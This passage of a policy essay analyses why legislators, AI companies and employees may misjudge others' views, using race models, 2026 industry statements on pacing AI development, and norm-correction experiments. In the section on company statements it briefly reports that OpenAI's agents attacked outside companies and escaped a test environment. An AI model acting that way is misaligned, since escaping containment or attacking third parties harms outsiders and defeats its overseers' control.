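Misperception of public opinion is a poor explanation for the difference between Congress and the states in passing AI laws. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and passed 14 of them. Members of Congress introduced 181 that year but passed no comprehensive AI law, which they attribute to a lack of consensus. State legislators and members of Congress answer to the same voters, and both state politicians and congressional aides have badly misjudged public opinion on other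 issues. Unless members of Congress misjudge opinion on AI much more than state legislators do, something else must account for most of the difference.

Voters may want AI regulation but care more about other things. Congressional offices decide what to work on partly by counting how many constituents write about each issue. An aide might know that two thirds of the district wants AI companies regulated and still leave the subject off the agenda because hardly anyone has called about it. A few hundred phone calls might change that decision, but telling the aide the latest poll result would not.

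Lobbying can work whether or not legislators misread public opinion. Companies might convince an office that voters share their position, as the experiment with employees' letters suggests. Or they might persuade a legislator who knows what voters want that the voters' preferred policy is a bad one. Lobbying can also fail, as it did when Colorado passed its insurance bill over the industry's opposition. Democrats controlled the legislature, and Republicans voted against the bill.

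That vote suggests party can matter more than who testifies. In the survey of congressional aides, 55% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said information from party leaders was extremely or very important to their advice. Leaders also influence which bills reach a vote, so a bill can fail even if most members support it and know their voters do too. But the Senate's vote on the moratorium shows that leaders can't always get their members to vote with them.

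Legislators could also be cautious about regulating AI because of competition with China, without misjudging public opinion. Poll results differ on whether Americans would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer. A senator who thinks voters are divided on that question may be right, even though most voters say they want AI regulated.

A survey of congressional aides could show how much misperception matters. Researchers could ask aides to estimate how many of every 100 constituents think the government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI, and then ask how many constituents have contacted the office about it. If the aides' estimates are close to the polls but few people have contacted the office, voters' priorities explain inaction better than misperception does. If most aides think that only a third of their constituents want more regulation,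 misperception becomes a much more plausible explanation. Researchers would still have to check whether the aides with the lowest estimates work for the members who are least willing to support AI bills, and whether those members would vote differently if they knew the real figure.

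## How beliefs about rivals, colleagues and users affect AI companies

An AI company that would like to slow down has to guess whether its rivals would slow down too. If it wrongly expects them to race, it may end up racing against companies that would also have preferred to slow down. But if a company would gain from racing whatever its rivals did, it may race even when it understands them perfectly.

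### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. If both slow, each gets a payoff of 4, because both have time to make their systems safe. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is an *assurance game*, in which each company prefers to slow if and only if it is confident enough that the other will.

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows:

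value of slowing = 4*p*

value of racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing is better when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is actually 80%, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. A company that believes *p* is 50% values slowing at 2.0 and racing at 2.5, so it races by mistake. A smaller error can also remove the reason to slow. Halving the log-odds, the illustration used earlier for people's drift toward 50%, turns 80% into exactly 2/3, where the two choices are worth the same.

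The game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* if the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever gets ahead wins most of the customers. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*.

| Chance that the rival slows | Value of slowing | Value of racing, assurance game | Value of racing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
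| 67% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, correcting a company's beliefs about its rival doesn't change its best choice, but changing the payoffs can. If a law reduced the payoff from racing by 2, a company that raced alone would get 3, and two companies that raced would each get nothing. Slowing would then be the better choice as long as there was any chance that the rival would slow.

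Mistaken beliefs are hard to spot in the assurance game because they can be self-fulfilling. If both companies expect a race, both race, and each has predicted the other's behaviour correctly. Each is wrong about what the other would have done if it had been more confident that its rival would slow down. Learning what the other company wants may not correct this. One company may know that its rival would prefer a joint slowdown and still expect it to race, because the rival doubts that the first company will slow down. They need something close to common knowledge that both prefer a joint slowdown, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

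Additional rivals make slowing harder to justify. If slowing pays only when everybody does it, and each of two rivals has an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that both do is 64%, just below the threshold. With three rivals it is 51%, and each would need a chance of about 87% to bring the total above two thirds. (Real companies react to the same news and to each other, so their choices aren't independent.)

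A company may also misjudge how bad it would be to lose. If being left behind is worth −4 rather than 0, slowing is the better choice only when the chance that the rival slows is above 86%, so even a company that correctly puts that chance at 80% will race. A company's leaders could come to see losing as this bad if they believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they must build it first to keep it from someone worse. Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA*. If the leaders of two companies both reason this way, at least one is probably too pessimistic about the other.

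### What the companies have said

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not promise to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea, but said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

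Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside companies. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
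2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

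At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

These statements fit both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, every company would prefer all of them slowing down to all of them racing, so each has a reason to want a law that binds everyone. The signers of the July letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which a company would feel in either game. Axios used the more pessimistic label in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

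A company is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still rather race when certain that its rivals would slow, and in an assurance game if it would rather slow too. Which it prefers depends on how dangerous its leaders think their own systems are. Suppose slowing together is worth 4 to a company commercially and racing alone is worth 5, but racing alone also adds a small chance of a disaster that would cost the company 20. Racing alone is then worse than slowing together if that added chance is above 5%. A company whose leaders put it at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one whose leaders put it at 10% is in an assurance game. Rival companies may therefore be in different games, and may be wrong about which one the other is in.

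### Why a public statement is weak evidence

In both games, a company is better off if its rival slows, whatever it plans to do itself. In the assurance game, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if it doesn't. So it has a reason to announce that it favours slowing even when it plans to race, and a rival that understands this should give the announcement little weight. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about such games in 1990.

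Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that AI executives were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that they are sincerely afraid of AI. But someone can fear a race, prefer that everyone slow down, and still race because the others might not slow down.

What companies do when they have something to lose is better evidence. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. By contrast, Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July. The pause set OpenAI back, but it followed a security breach, so it doesn't show that the company would slow down without one.

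Anthropic has said that, even if its rivals don't do the same, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations of models, the 14-day waits would gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540. Häggström thinks the difference exists because Amodei won't wait longer without a guarantee that competitors will too, and considers this indefensible for a company that might destroy the world. In an assurance game, though, a company that wants to slow down but doesn't trust its rivals to follow would be expected to wait less on its own than it wants the law to require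 of everyone.

How much embedded evaluators would help also depends on which game the companies are in. Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. If the companies are in an assurance game, evaluators could help a great deal, because each company could see that the others were keeping their promises. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks. He would be right in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that could see its rival slowing down would still race unless someone penalized it for racing.

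### Pausing to find out

A company could also slow down first and see whether others do the same. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops capability research on terms it sets itself, moves the affected staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows.

The example above shows why this could be attractive. Suppose the two companies choose each month for ten months. If both race throughout, each gets 20. A company that pauses for the first month while its rival races gets nothing that month. If the rival then joins the pause, the company that paused first gets 4 in each of the other nine months, or 36. If the rival doesn't join, both race and the company gets 18. Pausing for the first month is worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is above 1/9, compared with 2/3 when the companies choose only once.

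The same calculation applies in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival also has a reason to join the slowdown, because it can get 4 a month by slowing but only 2 by racing once the other company has resumed. So beliefs about rivals can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma if the companies choose repeatedly and can see each other's choices. The rival would lose this reason to slow near the end of the race, when there was no time left to retaliate, or if one month's lead was enough to win.

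Irving doubts that companies would carry out such plans just because game theory favours them. To keep a promise to pause if others do, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which in his view companies tend not to do. He therefore thinks a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional one.

Companies outside the agreement are another problem. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) and discusses a fallback plan in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together, but only for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. If that's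 right, the leading companies might be unable to slow for long even if they trusted each other completely.

The same problem arises between countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming slowly if negotiations fail. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. Even if they're right, restraint may not be rational for the companies, which stand to gain and lose different things.

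### When talking to a rival is a legal risk

The simplest way to correct a mistaken belief about a rival is to ask that rival. American antitrust law makes this risky because it restricts agreements between competitors that would harm customers.

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. Huamani reports that they allege the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

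A court would have to decide whether public expressions of support amount to an agreement. In terms of the games, they look like a weak one, since nobody specified how much to slow down or what would happen to a company that didn't. But the suit could still discourage companies from having the detailed private conversations that would make a slowdown possible. They would then have only public statements, which rivals have good reason to doubt.

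Even before the suit, the executives disagreed about how serious this obstacle was. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. His worry is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also let companies reduce competition and raise prices.

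### What employees think

A company's employees may disagree with its executives and with each other. Willison (2026) reports that the July letter had 1,324 signers by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei had also signed, so the letter was not a protest by staff against their bosses.

It is hard to estimate from the count what share of employees agreed with the letter, because nobody knows how many saw it, agreed and decided not to sign. The list's growth offers a small clue about whether many employees were waiting for others to sign first, as in Granovetter's threshold model. About 86% of the people who had signed by early August were on the list on the first day. If many had been waiting, more might have signed once they could see a thousand names. But some may have missed the letter or needed more than a few days to decide.

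Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused such a request, and the other two were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Each could refuse more easily if it was confident that the other would too. By signing together, employees at each company showed their counterparts at the other that they wanted to keep the limits.

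The most detailed report on what staff think about releasing models is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, and others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

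Two dozen sources can establish that employees at these companies seriously disagree, but not how many are on each side. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist. No AI company appears to have published a survey that asks employees both what they think about releasing its models and what they think their colleagues believe. Without one, nobody can calculate a perception gap for staff.

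The report is some evidence against pluralistic ignorance inside the companies, because employees who openly debate whether to release a model will learn a good deal about what their colleagues think. But they could be wrong about their executives. Several told Axios that their leaders were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Yet Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman had praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. Staff may be underestimating how worried these leaders are, or they may be judging them by their decisions, in which case they could believe the warnings and still expect the leaders to put profits first.

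### Other reasons to keep quiet

An employee who says nothing in public may know what colleagues think and have other reasons for staying silent. Employees could lose a well-paid job by speaking out, and those who own shares have another reason not to call for a slowdown. The people who know most about unreleased models must keep the details secret, though they can still discuss AI in general. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, published a long essay on slowing AI, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), under his own name and stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

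Critics can also expect attacks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of hostile posts and articles about former employees and others who warn about AI, which followed a widely shared resignation. Johnston suspects that people in the industry encouraged the attacks. An employee who has watched this happen might stay silent for fear of being attacked too, even without misjudging what colleagues believe.

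Others stay because they disagree with the critics, or because they think they can do more good from inside. Alexander takes the second view and defends safety-minded people who keep working at AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously do get results. Two employees could have the same fears and the same beliefs about their colleagues, yet one could stay and the other quit because they disagree about which does more good.

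Companies also form beliefs about the people they want to hire, and Amodei tries to influence those beliefs. He writes in his November essay that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the clearest example of a belief about other people's values changing what AI companies do, although it rests on Amodei's own account, without figures.

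Rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise the practice whether or not they care about it. This preference falsification would have a useful result, at least until rivals noticed that dropping the practice didn't hurt their hiring.

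### What companies expect users to believe about AI minds

Companies also have to anticipate whether users will think their products are conscious. In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay called *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He was concerned about "seemingly conscious AI", his term for a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people believe it is conscious, whether or not it feels anything. He thought companies could build one within two or three years by combining existing abilities such as fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims about its own experiences.

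Suleyman saw no evidence that current AI systems were conscious. He feared that many people would come to believe they were and would campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship, while others would become attached to chatbots and lose touch with reality. He wanted companies to stop encouraging the belief that AI is conscious and to design products that show as few signs of consciousness as possible and occasionally remind users what they are. He called research on model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

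Anthropic had begun such research in April 2025 with a different question, whether its models might have experiences that matter morally. It said there was no scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious, and that it wanted to look for precautions that required few resources, in case they could.

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations in its consumer apps when a user was persistently abusive and attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. In tests before release, one of them had shown what the company described as a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. Users could start a new conversation immediately, and Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation when somebody might be in danger. That November, it also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model (the learned numbers that make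 it up) for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them.

Much of the danger Suleyman describes depends on most people coming to believe that AI is conscious. Surveys so far have found much less of this belief than he predicts. His prediction could still come true, and even a fairly small group of believers could start a political campaign.

Anthropic's case for letting a model leave an abusive conversation rests on the chance that the model has interests of its own, so it would be the same even if no user thought Claude could suffer. User beliefs do play a part in Anthropic's policy on retiring models. One of its stated reasons for that policy is that some people value a particular model and lose something when it is retired.

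The two positions conflict over how users interpret such precautions. When a company protects its model from abuse, people may conclude that its experts think the model has feelings. Suleyman's worry is plausible, since expert opinion swayed people in the experiments with imaginary AI systems. But a company that followed his advice and trained its models to show no signs of an inner life would also remove some of the evidence that could show it was wrong. Suleyman would say that little is lost, because a system trained on human writing can produce those signs without feeling anything.

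Either approach could go wrong if a company misjudges what its users believe, and the users who contact it are a poor guide to the rest. If 2% of users firmly believe that a chatbot is conscious, and they write to the company ten times as often as other users, they will send about 17% of the messages it receives from users. Staff who read the messages could easily think the belief is several times as common as it is, much as congressional aides can misjudge opinion in a district from its mail.

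## What happens when people are told what others think

If voters, congressional aides or employees misjudge what others think, the obvious remedy is to show them how many people actually hold a view. Economists and psychologists have tried this on many topics. People usually revise their guesses about others but change their behavior less often. Hardly anyone has tried this with opinions about AI.

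### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports the most encouraging results, from an experiment in Riyadh with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. They met in groups of about 30 from the same area, and the average man knew half of the others in his group. Each man said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, but 87% had said yes.

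A random half of the men then saw charts of how their own group had answered. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who saw the charts, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who did not. Among men who had not overestimated support, the charts raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%. Among the 126 who had overestimated it, 31% signed up without seeing the charts and 28% after seeing them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

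Three to five months later, surveyors phoned the men and got usable answers from about three quarters of them. The wives of those who had seen the charts were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16% against 6%) and to have had an interview for one (6% against 1%). They were only slightly more likely to have such a job (9% against 7%), a difference that could be due to chance. All these figures come from what the husbands said. The men who had seen the charts still gave higher estimates of support among their neighbours, 57% on average against 44%, but both were far below 87%.

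Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so they can't rule out that the charts changed some of their opinions. But the effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start. Those men had apparently been holding back from signing up because of what they thought the neighbours would say.

The experiment also helps show whether people misjudge each other or only drift toward 50% when they have to type a number, which surveys alone can't do. A drift that halved the log-odds would turn 87% into 72%, so it could account for 15 of the 24 points of error. But sign-ups rose after the men saw the charts, which shouldn't have happened if they had known the true level of support all along, because they would have learned nothing new.

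With about 250 men in each half, the true increase in sign-ups could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. A second experiment makes it more believable that the effect is real. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Telling women beforehand that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

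A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate this support. But it found markedly different patterns when the questions concerned the effect of women's work on the family, so people can evidently misjudge what others think on one question but not on a closely related one.

Ordinary conversation may have the same effect as the charts. In a national survey of 703 men, those who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives were off by 40 points on average, while those who discussed it very often were off by 4. But men who expected disapproval may have avoided the subject for that reason, so it isn't clear whether talking less caused the error or resulted from it.

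### A climate message that changed almost nothing

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tested a similar correction on 3,653 people in 11 countries, including Brazil and Japan. Participants estimated how many of their compatriots believed humans were at least partly causing climate change. In every country, the average estimate was too low. Everyone then saw their own estimate again, and a random half also saw the actual national figure from a 2020 poll, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil.

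The analysis covered about 3,360 people who believed in human-caused climate change. Those who saw the real figure were no more willing to change how they lived, no more supportive of government action and no more confident that their country's citizens could make a difference than those who didn't see it. They may have been slightly more willing to tell strangers what they thought. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, so if 50% of the other group would speak up, 52% of this group would, but the plausible range includes zero.

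Geiger and colleagues ran a small follow-up with 219 Brazilians to check whether participants had simply ignored the figure. The message raised estimates of how many people believed in human-caused climate change by about 11 points, so the Brazilians, at least, had not ignored it. The figure may have failed to change anything else because it was about what people believe, not what they would do. Someone who learns that most people believe in climate change hasn't learned that most people would pay higher taxes or give up their cars, and estimates of what others would do rose by only about 1.5 points, which could be chance.

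The Saudi men worried about what their neighbours would think if their wives worked outside the home, which the neighbours would see. The charts showed them that those same neighbours didn't mind. By contrast, people don't need their neighbours' approval to support a climate policy in a survey, because their answers are anonymous.

Most opinions about AI regulation look more like the climate case. A voter who wants AI companies licensed risks little by telling a pollster so, and learning that 68% of Americans want more regulation gives her no new reason to want it. An engineer deciding whether to criticise an employer's safety practices in front of colleagues is in a position closer to that of the Saudi husbands. If accurate figures on what others think change behaviour anywhere in AI, they should do so in situations like the engineer's.

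### How typical are these results?

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured beliefs about other people, on subjects from tax evasion to immigration. The review includes the Saudi study, which Bursztyn also led. When researchers tried to correct those beliefs, the beliefs moved in the intended direction in all but one paper. In about 40% of the studies they moved at least halfway to the truth, and they never overshot it.

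To compare effects on behaviour, the review uses a *persuasion rate*, roughly the share of people not already doing something who start doing it because of the information. When everyone in one group gets the information and nobody in the other does, the formula is:

persuasion rate = (share who act with the information − share who act without it) / (1 − share who act without it)

For the Saudi sign-ups, this gives (0.320 − 0.235) / 0.765, or about 11%. Only about a third of the studies in the review had a rate above 10%, and the vast majority of those measured behaviour immediately after the correction. Many studies that measured it later found little or no effect. The rate for the Saudi job applications was also about 11%, which is unusual for behaviour measured months later.

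Time may not be the reason for the difference. Bursztyn and Yang point out that the studies that measured behaviour later were more often about politics, where behaviour may be harder to change anyway, and that very few studies measured the same behaviour both early and late.

| Source | Beliefs about others | Own opinion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Higher estimates of neighbours' support, still present after months | Asked only before the correction | More sign-ups, applications and interviews; no clear change in employment |
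| Geiger and colleagues | Higher estimates in the Brazilian follow-up | No change in support for government action | No change in willingness to alter one's lifestyle; perhaps slightly more willingness to speak (both stated intentions) |
| Bursztyn and Yang | Moved as intended in all papers but one | No separate result | Large changes mostly when measured at once |

### The nearest attempts with AI

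No published experiment appears to have tested what changes when a random group of people is told how many others worry about AI or support regulating it. The closest is an informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again. The argument that experts take the danger seriously raised estimates less than any other, including a decoy about AI's contribution to music production.

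People may care what experts think despite that result. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each one, so the ranking is partly luck. The argument also gave experts' estimate of the chance of extinction, for example 5%, rather than the number of experts who were worried. The median participant across the polls had started at 11%, and a commenter suggests that people lowered their estimates toward the experts' number. If so, they did care what experts thought, and they learned from the argument that experts were less worried than they were.

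Other studies tested arguments or wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and they heard a case for worrying, not a report of how many others worry. A much larger experiment, summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

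*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested how messages are framed, not how people respond to corrections. Its 1,063 American participants saw sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18 and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. These rankings are relative, so the messages about existential risk might still move people, and those about jobs might not move anyone to act.

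Some of the 18 messages appealed to what other people think, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that these did worse than concrete descriptions of risk. But choosing the more compelling of two messages is different from learning that you have misjudged your neighbours' views by 24 points.

### What a public statement adds to a poll

Each Saudi husband read the charts on his own phone, without knowing who else had seen them. That was enough because he only needed to believe that the neighbours wouldn't disapprove. But a company that would slow down only if its rivals did, or a senator who would back an AI bill only if twenty colleagues did, needs common knowledge, which a figure read in private doesn't provide.

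A signed public statement can make the signers' views common knowledge. The signers see each other's names, and anyone who reads about the statement in the news can assume that colleagues have read about it too. But as with the AI employees' letter of July 2026, the signatures don't show what share of the relevant people agree. A good poll gives that share but doesn't name the people who agree.

The two best-known statements about extreme AI risk made different use of this:

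| | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| What it calls for | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibiting superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Signers at launch | More than 350, mostly AI researchers and executives | More than 800, including scientists, politicians and celebrities |
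| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | All three signed | None of the three signed at launch |

The 2023 statement was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It committed nobody to anything, which is probably why rival executives could all sign it. Afterwards, a researcher who worried about extinction could be confident that colleagues knew Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, did too. This was close to the fire alarm Yudkowsky thought would never come, though it showed only that the worry was respectable and gave no date for the danger. The companies also learned little from it about which of their rivals would slow down.

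Signing the 2025 statement meant asking for a ban, so each signature is more informative than one on the earlier statement. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden. A reader who assumed that only one party worries about AI could learn otherwise from Bannon's and Rice's names. The number of signatures is less informative. It later passed 100,000, but even if all the signers were American, that would be about one in 2,600 American adults.

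The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 Americans alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The poll is a useful addition because a count of signatures doesn't show what share of the public agrees. Whether people know what the public thinks also matters more than usual here, because the statement makes public support one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

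The measured effects of the expert statements are small. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But searches show curiosity, and a person can learn from a headline that hundreds of experts are worried without looking anything up. Even search data seems to be missing for the 2025 statement. Nobody appears to have asked people, before and after either statement, how many experts or fellow citizens they thought were worried.

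Reactions to a statement also depend on its wording. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey that asked people who rejected the 2023 statement why they disagreed, and cautions that their answers may be about the statement itself more than AI risk in general. For example, someone could reject it only because it ranks AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

### How a figure can mislead

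The accuracy of a correction depends on the poll behind it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the question offered a different alternative. People who learn only the first figure replace one mistaken belief about public opinion with another. Invented or flattering figures can also make corrections look more effective than they are. Geiger and colleagues used real polls partly because many earlier environmental studies had used made-up ones.

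People who see accurate figures will sometimes learn that a worry is *less* common than they thought. The effective altruists whom AE Studio surveyed overestimated how highly other members of their community ranked the dangers of AI. In the experiments on attitudes to AI, people underestimated how much others liked the technology, so correcting them would have made AI look more popular. A campaigner who publishes only the corrections that help the cause would leave the public with a new misperception.

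Learning that a cause has more support than expected can also make people less likely to act on it. In a study published in 2019, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told a random group of students how many of their peers planned to attend an upcoming protest march in Hong Kong. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. Someone who learns that two thirds of the country already wants AI regulated might likewise see no need to call a senator.

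Treating the number of people who hold an opinion as evidence for it can be a serious mistake, depending on the subject. In a democracy, the number of people who want AI regulated is itself a reason to regulate it, though not a decisive one. The number of researchers who fear a catastrophe is weaker evidence that one is likely, because researchers know something about AI but can't observe the future.

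An accurate count of how many people think an AI system is conscious doesn't show whether it is. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when majorities can be trusted. Suppose 1,001 people judge independently whether a chatbot is conscious. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to 26%. If 1,000 of them copy the first, the majority is only as reliable as that one person. Nobody knows which case applies, because nobody has a test for machine consciousness to check people's judgements against.

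Experts' opinions have the same limitation. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the median estimate of the probability that computers could in principle have subjective experience was 90%. These experts have thought about the question more than most people, and their reasons are worth hearing, but the 90% figure summarises their judgements and adds nothing to those reasons.

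Publishing such counts could even create agreement. If people read that most of the public thinks chatbots are conscious, some will adopt that view, and the next survey will find more believers even though nobody has learned anything about chatbots. An experimenter could measure this effect by showing a random group an accurate figure and then asking for their own view, since any change would come purely from social influence.

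### An experiment that could settle it

For regulation, a decisive test would combine the Saudi design with the question the Annenberg Public Policy Center already asks:

1. A representative sample of adults divide 100 Americans among those who think the government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI, and those who don't know. Accurate estimates earn money. The participants also estimate a few neutral figures, such as the share of people who own pets, as a baseline.
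2. The researchers randomly assign each person to see either the actual poll result or an equally accurate result on an unrelated subject.
3. Everyone gives their own view, in the same words as the first question, and estimates the public's view again. They then choose between keeping $5 and having the researchers deliver a message about AI, for or against regulation, to their member of Congress.
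4. The researchers repeat the questions three to five months later.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose 60% of the comparison group say that the government has done too little, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05²

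which is about 1,470 people. That may be too few. An effect as small as the one on willingness to speak in the climate study would raise 60% to only about 61.9%, and finding it would take around 10,000 people per group. People who guessed correctly at the start learn nothing from the poll result, so they dilute the average effect as well.

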